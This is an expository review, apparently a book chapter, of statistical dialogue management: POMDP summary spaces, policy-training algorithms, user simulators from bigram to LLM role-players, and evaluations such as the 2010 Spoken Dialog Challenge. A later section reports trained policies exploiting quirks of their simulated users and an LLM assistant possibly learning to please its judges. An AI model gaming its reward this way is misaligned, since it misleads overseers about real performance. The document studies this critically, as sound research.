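Even with a compact belief, a dialogue manager has far too many possible actions to compare. A weather service covering N cities can ask for the city, confirm any of the N cities, or give the forecast for any of them, which makes 1 + 2N actions. Hardly any are sensible at a given moment. For example, there is little reason to confirm Denver if Seattle is the most likely city.

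Researchers therefore let the policy work in a smaller "summary space". The system updates its full belief after every turn and extracts a few features, such as the probability of the most likely city. The policy picks one of three summary actions: ask, confirm or give the forecast. A handwritten rule fills in the details, so that "confirm" becomes confirm(city=Seattle). Young and colleagues say a typical system describes its belief with 5 to 25 features, mostly chosen by hand.

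The simplest way to list the candidate actions is to allow every type of dialogue act and insert the most likely value. This includes some unsuitable actions, such as greeting the caller mid-conversation. Alternatively, an ordinary handwritten manager can run alongside the POMDP and determine which actions are permitted at each turn. A bank could use it to guarantee that the system checks a password before moving any money. Williams reports that training is faster and more reliable with such restrictions. However, a designer may accidentally exclude the best action, as NJFun's builders could have done when they allowed two actions in each state.

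Summary space has the same problem with the Markov assumption as NJFun, because two calls with different histories can produce the same few features. The belief already reflects much of the history, so the loss is probably smaller than in an MDP that stores one recognition result. But the policy now solves an approximate decision problem whose states are the features, rather than the exact POMDP.

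### Training the policy

Researchers trained policies in summary space with several algorithms, which needed different kinds of data.

Monte Carlo control covers the summary space with a grid of points. After each dialogue, the algorithm calculates the return from every turn onward and adds it to a running average, called the Q-value, for that turn's action at the nearest grid point. The system usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability it picks one at random to keep trying alternatives. Because Monte Carlo control averages actual returns from the rest of the dialogue, it is less affected than value iteration when the features leave out relevant history.

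The grid needs enough points to distinguish situations that call for different actions, but few enough that each point gets adequate data. Young and colleagues report that 750 to 1,000 points were enough for a system with five features and ten summary actions, after about 100,000 simulated dialogues.

Least-squares policy iteration does without a grid. It assumes that a Q-value is a weighted sum of features,

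Q(b, a) ≈ φ(b, a) · θ

where φ(b, a) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. Every recorded turn supplies a belief, an action, a reward and the next belief. The Q-value before the action should equal the reward plus the discounted Q-value afterwards, so each turn yields one equation in the unknown weights. The algorithm finds the weights that fit all the equations best, switches to the policy with the highest resulting Q-values, and repeats until nothing changes.

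Natural actor-critic adjusts the policy itself. It gives each action a score, θ · φₐ(b), and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | b, θ) = exp(θ · φₐ(b)) / Σ exp(θ · φₐ′(b))

It then follows the policy gradient, corrected because a small change in one weight can alter behaviour much more than the same change in another. Promising actions get higher probabilities, so the system wastes fewer dialogues on unpromising ones than it would with uniform random exploration. Learning is still slow, and this method also takes around 100,000 dialogues.

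| Method | What it learns | Dialogues it can use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo control | An average return for each action at each grid point | New ones under the current policy | About 100,000 dialogues; the grid grows quickly with added features |
| Least-squares policy iteration | Weights that predict Q-values | An existing collection or new ones | The collection must contain varied choices; features must be few |
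| Natural actor-critic | Weights that set the probability of each action | New ones under the current policy | About 100,000 dialogues; features must be few |

The number of features is limited because both weight-based methods solve a system of equations, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of features. Doubling the features makes that step take eight times as much computation.

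Least-squares policy iteration looks like the obvious choice for a company with years of recorded calls. But a working system usually makes the same choice in the same situation, so its recordings lack the variety that NJFun's random choices supplied. The other two methods need more than 300 times as many dialogues as NJFun's builders collected, so researchers trained them on simulated callers. (A later algorithm, GP-SARSA, learned fast enough to train on people.)

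Training this way involved two models of the caller. A simple one inside the dialogue manager supplied P(u′ | g′, a) for the belief update, and a more elaborate program outside it simulated the caller. Because the two are separate, the policy can learn from simulated calls to confirm more often when the simple model is overconfident, for example when a belief of 0.80 is right only 70 percent of the time. This works only if the simulator behaves enough like real callers.

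### What tracking and learning each contributed

A POMDP system differs from an ordinary one in two ways, because it tracks a belief and it learns a policy. Developers can adopt either without the other. A BUDS experiment by Thomson and Young, which Young and colleagues describe, shows the contribution of each by comparing three managers for a fictitious tourist town:

- a handwritten manager that considered only the most likely input
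- BUDS with a handwritten policy
- BUDS with a policy trained by natural actor-critic

Simulated callers asked about hotels, restaurants and bars. The reward was 20 for a successful dialogue, minus the number of turns. To succeed, a manager had to offer a suitable venue and supply any other details the caller wanted. The researchers varied the rate of incorrect concepts reaching the manager from 0 to 50 percent, and ran 5,000 dialogues for each manager at each rate.

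At low error rates, all three managers earned about the same reward. At higher rates, handwritten BUDS did better than the manager without a belief state, and trained BUDS did better still. Handwritten BUDS uses no reinforcement learning, so its gain came from belief tracking, and the trained version's further gain came from reinforcement learning.

The toy travel task also supports the gain from tracking, since both policies were learned and only one had a belief state. The evidence for learning is weaker. Paek's complaint about handwritten baselines applies here, because the training algorithm optimised the same reward used to score the managers, while the handwritten policy was a person's attempt at good behaviour. Training also took so many dialogues that only simulated callers could supply them, and the managers were then tested on simulated callers. Paek calls it "essentially cheating"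 to train and test with the same simulated user.

Writing a good policy for a belief state by hand is also unusually difficult. Williams observes that dialogue designers are not used to deciding what to do with a distribution over possible goals. The handwritten policy for BUDS may therefore have made poor use of the belief state, in which case part of the gain from learning reflects the weakness of the handwritten policy. Williams cites two tests with paid human subjects in which optimised policies completed more dialogues than handwritten ones, so the gain was not confined to simulation.

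Later work extended natural actor-critic to tune the parameters of the belief-update models together with the policy, adjusting both to raise the reward. This outperformed training the policy alone, though Young and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned parameters were no longer probabilities in the usual sense.

### Bus callers in Pittsburgh

For the 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge, research teams supplied four systems to answer Pittsburgh's bus information line when the human operators were off duty (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011, *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*). Let's Go, an automated service from Carnegie Mellon University, had done this job since 2005. Speech researchers first tried all four systems on set tasks, and the three most stable then took real calls from the public on 14 days each in July and August 2010.

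Black and colleagues do not identify the systems. Young and colleagues do: SYS1 was the hand-built baseline, and SYS3 and SYS4 used POMDPs. (All four authors of that review had worked on systems in the challenge.)

| Measure | SYS1 (hand-built) | SYS3 (POMDP) | SYS4 (POMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, researchers calling | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Completion, public calling | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
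| Word error rate, researchers calling | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Word error rate, public calling | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Average length of a public call | 111 s | 80 s | 126 s |

When members of the public called, SYS4's completion rate was 11.6 percentage points higher than the hand-built system's, a difference of over four times its standard error. SYS3's lead of 4.3 points was about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. SYS3 had been far ahead in calls from researchers, but with the public its word error rate rose from 28 to 43 percent and its completion rate fell by 25 points.

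A system's raw completion rate depends on both how well it handles recognition errors and how many it encounters. The organisers therefore fitted a curve for each system, giving its probability of success at each word error rate. Young and colleagues conclude that the hand-built system did slightly better at low error rates, which they attribute to its years of refinement, and that both POMDP systems performed better at high ones. The simulations also showed a POMDP advantage when recognition was poor.

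Black and colleagues instead emphasize that the same curves show a very similar relationship between word errors and success for all the systems, despite their different designs. They attribute much of the variation in live completion to word error rate, but report no test of whether the curves differ. The live results therefore give modest support to the claim that POMDP systems are more robust, much less than the gap between SYS4 and SYS1 suggests at first.

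The challenge results also cannot show whether belief tracking or a learned policy helped, because each system had its own recogniser, prompts and confirmation strategies, all of which affect the error rate. SYS4 always collected one piece of information at a time, which made its calls the longest of the three. Black and colleagues think this approach probably improved recognition with live callers, but a hand-built flowchart can also ask for one piece of information at a time.

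## Building a simulated user

NJFun could learn from 311 training dialogues because its designers left the algorithm only 42 choices, each between two actions. More ambitious systems needed far more data than anyone had. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) puts the typical annotated corpus at about 1,000 dialogues, while even trivial problems easily exceed 100,000 combinations of state and action. Training on people is also difficult because a policy usually starts out choosing at random, and few callers would put up with the early dialogues. One tourist-information system took about 25,000 practice dialogues before its average reward levelled off.

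Recordings of an older system cannot fill the gap, because they contain only callers' answers to the questions that system asked. If the policy under training asks a different question, there is no reply to look up. Value iteration can still combine actions from different calls into a strategy that no single call followed, as it did for NJFun, so Schatzmann and colleagues go a little too far when they suggest that an optimal strategy may be impossible to learn from a fixed corpus of any size. But value iteration needs varied logs, and the designers have to settle the states and actions before they start recording.

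Researchers used recorded conversations to build a program that plays the user, and trained the policy on conversations with that program. Most of these user simulators exchange dialogue acts with the dialogue manager rather than text or speech, because people can express one intention in many sentences and the policy only has to choose among acts.

### The n-gram user

An n-gram model predicts the next item in a sequence from the n − 1 items before it. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed in 1997 to predict the user's next dialogue act this way. Ideally the prediction would depend on the whole conversation, but they had too little data for that, so they kept only the system's latest act:

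P(user act | everything so far) ≈ P(user act | last system act)

This is a bigram model, fitted by counting how often recorded callers gave each reply to each system act. Each reply suits the question before it but doesn't depend on the user's earlier replies. *Consistent Goal-Directed User Model for Realisitc Man-Machine Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue Simulation* (Pietquin, 2006) includes a call to a train-booking system in which a bigram user asks to go to Paris and gives Brussels as its departure city. When the system asks it to confirm the trip from Brussels to Paris, the user says it wants to leave from Paris, and then confirms a trip from Paris to Paris.

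Such calls can last a long time. Pietquin adds that their average length varies with the number of possible answers to a question, presumably because two random draws from a long list of cities rarely match.

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert later set the probability of a reply to zero if it made no sense after the last system act. After a question about one slot, for instance, the model had one probability that the user would fill that slot and another that the user would fill a different one. A few such probabilities determined how cooperative the simulated user was and how much initiative it took. Each reply still depended only on the last system act, so the user could keep changing its goal or repeating itself during a call.

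A longer history helps somewhat. Georgila, Henderson and Lemon tried values of n from two to five and got the best predictions with four. But their description of the dialogue allowed about 10⁸⁷ states, so many sequences of states cannot have occurred in the training data.

### Users with a goal

Scheffler and Young gave the simulated user a goal, a table of slots and values that stays fixed for the whole call. They mapped out every path a conversation could take. At some points the simulator chooses the next step at random, with probabilities estimated from data, and at others the goal determines it. In a cinema-booking example, the simulator first chooses at random whether the user mumbles something incomprehensible. Otherwise, the user asks for a list of films or for showtimes, depending on its goal.

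This fixed the inconsistency, but someone had to anticipate every path, which is much the same work as drawing the flowchart that reinforcement learning was meant to replace. An existing prototype system could automate part of this work.

Pietquin did without the map. He kept the kind of probabilities that Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert had used and made them depend on a goal and a memory:

P(user fills slot i | system asks for slot i, goal, memory)

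In his train-booking example, the goal gives each of five slots a value and a priority, high or low. The memory is a set of counters, one per slot, which increase as the system keeps returning to the same slot. Pietquin tested this user on a system that chose its moves at random. The user gave 1 p.m. as its arrival time and refused to consider a later one, because that slot had high priority. When the system asked yet again for the destination, the user said goodbye and hung up. (In the printed call it also agrees that it is going to Brussels, although its goal is Paris. The underlying dialogue act names no city, so this is probably a slip in writing out the sentences.)

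Training with a simulated user that can hang up discourages the policy from repeating itself. But Pietquin set many of the simulated user's probabilities by hand because there was too little suitable data to estimate them all.

### The agenda-based user

Researchers needed a working system to record conversations, but they needed recorded conversations to train the system. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a hidden person can play the system, but the resulting dialogues may resemble talk between two people more than talk with a machine. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) therefore designed a simulated user simple enough to work without any data.

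Its goal has two parts. The constraints describe the place the user wants, and the requests list what the user wants to find out about it. The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts the user still has to perform, with the most urgent on top. The simulator runs as follows:

1. Draw a goal at random from the system's database. Put one inform act on the agenda for each constraint and one request act for each request, with a goodbye at the bottom.
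2. Draw a number n, usually small, and pop the top n acts off the agenda. Together they form the user's turn.
3. When the system responds, update the goal. Fill in any request that the response answers, and add or change a constraint if the response calls for it.
4. For each item in the system's response, push one act onto the agenda, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the item and the goal.
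5. Delete duplicates, empty acts and requests for facts the user already has, then return to step 2.

In the published example, the user is looking for a bar in the centre of town that serves beer, and wants its name, address and telephone number.

| System's last move | Agenda, top first | Acts popped for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | inform(type=bar), inform(drinks=beer), inform(area=central), three requests (name, address, phone), goodbye | inform(type=bar), inform(drinks=beer) |
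| Accepts "wine bar" and asks for the price range | negate(drinks=beer), inform(pricerange=cheap), inform(area=central), the same three requests, goodbye | negate(drinks=beer) |
| Asks whether the bar should serve beer | affirm(), inform(pricerange=cheap), inform(area=central), the same three requests, goodbye | affirm(), inform(pricerange=cheap), inform(area=central) |
| Offers Murphy's on Main Square | request(phone), goodbye | request(phone) |
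| Gives the number | goodbye | goodbye |

In the second row, the system has mistaken "beer" for "wine". Its response contains two items, so the simulator pushes two acts onto the stack, an answer about the price and then a correction on top of it. The user pops only the correction, so the answer about the price stays on the stack until the next turn, after the system has asked something else. A bigram user would no longer have a record of the price question by then. In the fourth row, the offer supplies a name and an address, so the clean-up step deletes the requests for them.

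The stack also helps early in training, when the policy is still choosing actions at random, because the simulated user can respond to an irrelevant question by continuing to pursue its own goal.

The method needs few probabilities because each push depends on a single item. If the system's act has M items, the probability of a particular set of pushes is

P(push₁ | item₁, goal) × P(push₂ | item₂, goal) × … × P(push_M | item_M, goal)

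Schatzmann and colleagues set all of these by hand and trained a POMDP dialogue manager on the resulting simulator. Forty people then held 160 dialogues with the system. The recogniser got 29.8 percent of their words wrong, yet the system recommended a correct venue in 145 of the dialogues (90.6 percent). The trial included no second policy for comparison, and every task had a solution. It shows that a hand-set simulator can produce a usable system, but not how much a more realistic simulator would have improved that system.

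### Training the agenda on recordings

Recordings contain what users said but not what was still on their agendas. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* addresses the problem of training the model on real dialogues. Schatzmann and Young (2009) describe a solution in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, which treats the agenda as a hidden variable.

For each recorded dialogue, the training program lists every possible order of the initial agenda. After each system act, it branches into all the agendas that the possible pushes could produce, then keeps only those that have the acts in the user's actual reply at the top. It also drops very unlikely branches and merges identical ones. The program uses the surviving sequences to infer which pushes probably took place and re-estimate the push probabilities. It then repeats the process with the new probabilities. This procedure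 is called expectation-maximisation.

Without further simplification, even 160 dialogues would be far too few. Schatzmann and Young grouped the system's acts into about 30 conditions, such as "the system's value contradicts the goal", and the pushes into about 30 types, which leaves around 900 probabilities. A good deal of the simulator remained hand-written:

| Part of the simulator | Source |
|---|---|
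| Probability of each type of push in each condition | Learned |
| Number of acts popped, given the type of act on top | Learned from counts |
| Grouping of real acts into conditions and push types | Hand-written |
| Changes to the goal | Hand-written, with no randomness |
| Clean-up of the agenda | Hand-written |

The rules for changing the goal are the most restrictive part. A user can add a constraint when the system asks about it, but cannot give one up when no venue fits, as real callers often do. Schatzmann and colleagues' survey gives the example of a passenger who wants a window seat until an aisle seat turns out to be much cheaper. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues took a different approach in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*. Their simulator has random decision points between receiving a system act and replying, and they estimated the probabilities at those points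 from real dialogues.

### Neural users

Researchers later replaced much of this design with trained neural networks. El Asri and colleagues in 2016, and Gür and colleagues in 2018, used sequence-to-sequence models. Kreyssig and colleagues trained the simulator in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* (2018) on conversations between real people and a restaurant-recommendation system. The simulator generates its own goal and can change it during a conversation. To make this possible, the researchers first had to convert the goal labels in their data into a form the simulator could reproduce when running on its own.

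Researchers trained one policy on the neural user and another on an agenda-based user, then tested each on both simulators and on real people. The policy trained on the neural user did better in both tests. But a neural user needs recordings from the right domain, unlike an agenda-based user with hand-set probabilities. In 2018, before simulators built from large language models, the agenda-based user was still among the most popular tools for training dialogue policies.

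### Simulating the recogniser's mistakes

A user simulator produces perfectly clear dialogue acts, which a real dialogue manager never receives, so researchers put an error model between the simulator and the dialogue manager. Fazel-Zarandi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, consider realistic conditions vital for a policy trained in simulation to work in a deployed voice assistant.

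For an MDP manager, the error model can replace the user's act with a wrong one some of the time. A POMDP manager uses the whole list of guesses, so the error model has to generate a list with a confidence score for each entry. If the user's act is inform(food=Chinese), the error model might return inform(food=Japanese) at 0.5, inform(food=Chinese) at 0.3 and an empty act at 0.2. Young and colleagues stress that these scores should behave like those of the actual recogniser, because the information in them significantly affects performance. For example, if the right act appears on simulated lists more often than on real ones, the policy will learn to rely on the list too much.

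The error rate should also vary with the question. In the day-and-month example, the choice between open and narrow questions depended entirely on how much more often the recogniser failed after an open one. A policy trained with a single fixed error rate would learn to ask open questions every time.

Training with a realistic error rate does not guarantee a better policy. Schatzmann and Young trained one policy without errors and another with a simulated error rate of 25 percent, using the same trained agenda, and tested both with 36 people. The recogniser's top guess was wrong in 28.3 percent of turns, close to the simulated rate. The policy trained with errors did better on partial task completion, but its other completion scores and its satisfaction ratings were generally lower. As recognition got worse, dialogues with real users suffered only slightly while those with simulated users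 suffered a lot, which seems to explain the result.

### Judging a simulated user

Schatzmann, Georgila and Young observed in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that researchers had tested few user simulators quantitatively on real data. One test is to stop a recorded dialogue before a user's turn, have the simulator produce that turn, and compare it with the real one. Precision is the share of simulated acts that match the real turn, and recall is the share of real acts that the simulator produced. If a real caller gave a destination and a date, and the simulator gave the same destination, a time and a "yes", precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2.

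On data held back from training, some of the better simulators scored around 35 percent on both measures, while the bigram user scored 20 percent. These low scores are hard to interpret because the measures penalise any reply that the recorded caller did not give, however natural, and a second human caller in the same position might well have said something different.

Perplexity avoids comparing single replies. It measures how much probability the simulator assigned to the m acts a₁ … a_m in a recorded dialogue:

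PP = 2^H, where H = −(1/m) log₂ P(a₁, a₂, …, a_m)

A perplexity of 8 means that the simulator's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely acts. Low perplexity suggests that the simulator predicts users well in conversations like the recorded ones, but its purpose is to respond to strategies that the recorded system never tried.

Researchers also compared whole collections of dialogues. They ran the simulator with the dialogue manager used in the recorded calls and checked whether the simulated calls matched the recorded ones in average length, success rate, mix of dialogue acts and share of questions answered. This can expose a simulator that always gives the most likely reply and so lacks the variety of real callers, but it can miss serious faults. If half of all callers answer every question and the other half answer none, a simulator in which every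 caller answers each question with probability one half would show the same share of questions answered, although no real caller behaves that way. Schatzmann and colleagues criticise the simulators in their survey on similar grounds, arguing that traits such as patience and expertise should stay fixed within a call and vary between callers.

The most direct test of a training simulator is how well the resulting policy works with people. In the trial with 36 people, Schatzmann and Young also tested a policy trained on an older agenda-based user with hand-written, largely deterministic rules. The reward was 100 points for a completed task, minus one point per turn. The policy from the trained agenda averaged 83 points, and the policy from the hand-written user averaged 72. Participants thought they had completed the task in 97 percent of dialogues with the first policy and 83 percent with the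 second.

Yet the trained agenda predicted scores less accurately than the hand-written user. When recognition was nearly perfect, dialogues with real users scored about 80 points. The hand-written user had predicted about 95, and the trained agenda less than 60. Schatzmann and Young suggest that a simulator for training may benefit from more varied behaviour than real users show, because this prepares the policy for the unexpected. A simulator for testing mainly has to rank policies in the right order, and both of theirs ranked these two correctly.

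Trials with people were expensive, and many projects had no working system. In 2006, researchers usually tested a policy on the same simulator that had trained it, a practice Paek objected to.

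## When a policy exploits its simulated user

Paek had a practical reason to object, which was that a policy can do well with the simulated user it was trained on and badly with people, and testing it on the same simulator does not reveal the problem. Young and colleagues wrote in 2013 that policy optimisation is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a simulated user, so researchers could easily get very high scores in simulation and then poor results in field trials. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), an overview of the field, calls the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of training policies this way.

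### One question for four facts

Suppose a flight-booking system needs an origin, a destination, a date and a time. It earns 20 points for getting all four and loses one point per question. The simulated user always answers every part of a question, and the speech recogniser makes no mistakes. Asking for everything at once has a return of 20 − 1 = 19, and asking four separate questions has a return of 20 − 4 = 16, so the algorithm learns to ask the four-part question.

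Now suppose that a real caller hangs up on hearing that question with probability q, which leaves the system with −1. The expected return becomes

19(1 − q) − q = 19 − 20q

The learned policy's expected return falls below the cautious policy's 16 when more than 15 percent of callers hang up. If 30 percent hang up, it is 13, which is three points worse than the cautious policy, although the simulator predicted it would be three points better. More training in the simulator cannot correct this error, because no simulated caller ever hangs up.

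Here the algorithm found the best policy for the simulated user it was given. But searching for the highest estimated return favours actions whose returns the simulator overestimates, as probably happened with NJFun's estimated MDP.

### Policies tested on other simulators

Something very like the four-part question appeared in an early experiment. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) fitted three simulated users to 697 recorded calls to four hand-built travel systems: the bigram user, the more constrained user of Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, and Pietquin's user with a goal and a memory. They then trained one policy on each user for 100,000 dialogues. The reward was 20 points for filling and confirming four slots, minus one point per system action. Ten times as much training did not change the policies.

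The researchers tested the policies with a finer score that gave 25 points for each slot filled, another 25 for each slot confirmed, and subtracted one point per action. The bigram policy averaged 129.9 on its own simulator. The best hand-built system averaged 108.2 in recordings with real callers, so the learned policy appeared to be 20 percent better, although comparing results from simulated and real callers was already unfair. When they tested the bigram policy on Pietquin's simulated user, its average fell to 62.9. The policies trained on the other two simulated users still did well on the bigram user.

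The bigram policy had learned to exploit implicit confirmations, in which a system mentions a value without asking about it, as in "a flight to Boston". In the recordings, callers often said something after a turn that contained an implicit confirmation. The bigram user copied this, but could not learn that an implicit confirmation on its own may get no reply. The policy therefore produced many turns that only confirmed values implicitly. Pietquin's user usually stayed silent after such a turn, and the policy spent several turns trying again.

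The cross-test missed another fault because all three simulators shared it. None of the simulated users became less likely to answer as the number of questions increased. Every learned policy opened by asking for all four slots at once. On average, they requested more than 90 percent of the missing slots in each state, while the hand-built systems requested between 24 and 43 percent. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to be misrecognised and to hang up more often, but they did not test the policies on people.

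They did check the policies against the recordings, by measuring whether calls scored higher when the system had acted more like a learned policy. The correlation was 0.28 for the policy trained on Pietquin's user, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. The policies rank in the same order as in the cross-test, but the correlations are weak. Also, no system in the recordings behaved like the learned policies, so the recordings provide little evidence of how callers would react to the opening question.

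In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) ran a larger cross-test that also included human users. Their systems found restaurants and made reservations. Three of the simulated users followed an agenda with hand-written rules, and three learned their behaviour from 1,310 recorded conversations. For wording, some simulators used fixed templates, others retrieved sentences that real users had written, and others generated new sentences. The researchers trained one policy on each simulator, ran 200 test dialogues for every pairing of policy and simulator, and had 100 paid online workers try each policy. In the last column below, "yes" counts as 100, "partially solved" as 50 and "no" as 0.

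| Simulator used for training | Success on that simulator (%) | Average success on the other five (%) | "Did it solve your problem?" (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Learned, templates | 99.0 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5 | 50.0 | 82.3 |
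| Learned, end to end | 77.0 | 39.9 | 60.7 |

The policy that scored best on its own simulator came fifth with people. The policy that did best with people, by a negligible margin, had come fifth on its own simulator. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rank correlation with scores from people (last column) is −0.09 for scores on a policy's own simulator (first column) and 0.83 for scores on unfamiliar simulators (second column). Six policies are too few for precise figures, but success on unfamiliar simulators was clearly the better predictor of success with people.

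Testing a policy with a different simulated user was a poor guide to the size of the problem, however. The policy trained on the learned user with templates succeeded in 99 percent of dialogues with that user, but in only 23 percent with the agenda-based user that retrieved its sentences. People gave the policy a score of 78.1. Although that score is on a different scale, it suggests that the 23 percent result greatly underestimated how well the policy would work with people.

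Shi and colleagues attribute the weakness of the policies trained on learned users to limited experience. Those simulators followed the main paths in the recorded conversations and seldom asked whether there was "anything else", while the agenda users had an explicit rule for asking it. So a policy can fail with people because it had too little practice with requests they make, even if it never exploited its simulator. The bigram policy, by contrast, earned reward from replies that real callers would not give. Both kinds of policy look good on the simulator used to train them.

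Ratings of the simulators' conversations did not identify the best simulator for training. Ten volunteers rated sample conversations from each simulator. They gave the learned user with templates the highest overall score, 4.74 out of 5. The agenda-based user with retrieved sentences scored 3.74, and the one with generated sentences scored 3.36. People preferred the two policies trained with these lower-rated simulators.

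### How language models behave as users

A developer can now simulate the user by prompting a large language model to act as a customer with a particular goal. This needs no recordings or hand-written agenda. The model also stays consistent with its goal far better than a bigram user does, but it has biases of its own.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these on tau-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They used the same customer-service agent throughout.

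The simulators were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. Only 1 percent of turns from OpenAI's GPT-4o were short, compared with 29 percent of human turns, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of human turns. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers immediately, while people often began with a vague request. When a conversation went badly, people complained and simulators tried another approach. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

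The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. Some of that difference may come from participants misreading or forgetting details of their assigned roles, because tau-bench counts a task as complete only if the final database is exactly right. Still, most of the general-purpose simulators gave the agent a higher success rate than people did, which fits the differences between simulated and human behaviour.

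One proposed explanation is assistant bias, the tendency of a model trained as a helpful assistant to stay cooperative and focused on the task when it plays somebody else. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They had the model reflect on each of 720 conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction associated with the user's role. Most of the assistant-like traits they examined, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed the other way.

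They then added this direction to the activations while the model wrote requests. At one layer of the network, adding it raised the average rating for user-like style from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.05. Adding the direction also made the model more likely to give up. When shown real conversations, the model predicted that the user would leave in 48 percent of them without the change and in 67 percent with the strongest version, but it picked the right turn in at most 6 percent. In simulated maths tutoring, the same adjustment exaggerated the behaviour the prompt asked for. The experiments support the idea that the assistant's role interferes with the user's, but they do not show which part of a model's training is responsible.

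A simulated user that never gives up is like the caller in the four-part example who never hangs up. Neither study trained a policy, but they show weaknesses that a policy could exploit and, for tau-bench, test scores that are probably too high.

### What happens to assistants trained on them

The evidence on trained policies comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of one small language model as assistants and changed only the simulated user. Three of the four simulated users were a larger model playing a role. The plain version had a prompt and a goal, another began with a real person's opening message, and another had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was the same larger model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations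 with chatbots. Two other language models judged each training conversation, and their average score was the reward.

The table first gives each assistant's win rate against the untrained starting assistant on WildBench, a test built from WildChat conversations not used in training, and then its win rate in a study with 283 people. The last two columns give the judges' scores out of 100 when the assistant talked to the plain role-playing user and to a separate user fine-tuned on later conversations.

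| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench (%) | Wins with people (%) | Score with plain role-player | Score with separate fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 55.4 | 50.6 | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real opening | 59.9 | not tested | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, personas | 61.3 | not tested | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4 | 58.1 | 88.7 | 82.8 |

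Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulated user by 20 points, but people did not significantly prefer it to the starting assistant. It won 50.6 percent of comparisons, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 46.5 to 54.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 percent of comparisons against the starting assistant and 57.3 percent against the role-player's assistant, both significant results. A policy can therefore still exploit its simulated user when a language model plays that user. In this experiment, the exploitation wasted the training but did not make the assistant measurably worse.

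The simulated user is probably not the only cause of the gap between scores and people's preferences. The assistant trained with the role-player also gained 12 points with the separate fine-tuned user, but this gain did not appear with people either. The same judges scored training and these tests, so the assistant may have learned to score well with those judges. This doesn't undermine the comparison between simulated users, because every assistant had the same judges.

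The human study covered only writing tasks, such as blog posts and personal statements, and only the plainest of the three role-players. It is unknown whether people would also prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to one trained with personas. The former won 58.5 percent of those comparisons on WildBench, which suggests they would, but WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data and may favour that assistant.

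### Comparing the remedies

Young and colleagues suggested training and testing on different simulators. This can detect a problem but doesn't fix the policy, and it works only if the simulators differ in the relevant respect. All three of the 2005 simulated users tolerated the four-part question. A test user can also be too easy. The bigram user gave all three of the 2005 policies similar scores, and in the 2019 experiment the learned user with templates gave five of the six policies between 96.5 and 99 percent. Averaging over several simulators has worked better, and in 2019 the averages roughly matched people's ranking of the policies. In the 2026 experiment, the separate fine-tuned user ranked the three assistants that had been tested on people consistently with the human results.

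Training on a mixture of simulated users should make it harder for a policy to exploit one user's quirks. None of these experiments trained a single policy on several different simulators, so the evidence is indirect. The role-player with personas comes closest. The assistant trained with it did better on WildBench than the one trained with the plain role-player, but beat the one trained with real opening messages only 51 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error. In 2019, the agenda user that retrieved real sentences produced a better policy than the one that used templates, and its more varied wording may have helped.

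Fitting the simulator to real conversations has given mixed results. The neural user of Kreyssig and colleagues trained a better policy than an agenda-based user. Fine-tuning also clearly helped Suh and colleagues. Their results improved further with a larger fine-tuned simulator, but not significantly with a larger role-playing model. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, however, simulated users learned from data produced worse policies than most of the hand-written ones. The amount of data may explain this, as 1,310 conversations contain few examples of anything unusual and WildChat is hundreds of times larger. The data must also suit the task. UserLM-8B, another model fine-tuned on WildChat users, scored only 62.0 on the tau-bench index, below most of the general-purpose models in the main comparison. In older work, it was often unclear whether the data was responsible for good results,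 because simulators built from recorded conversations still had many hand-made parts, as Rieser and Lemon point out in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*.

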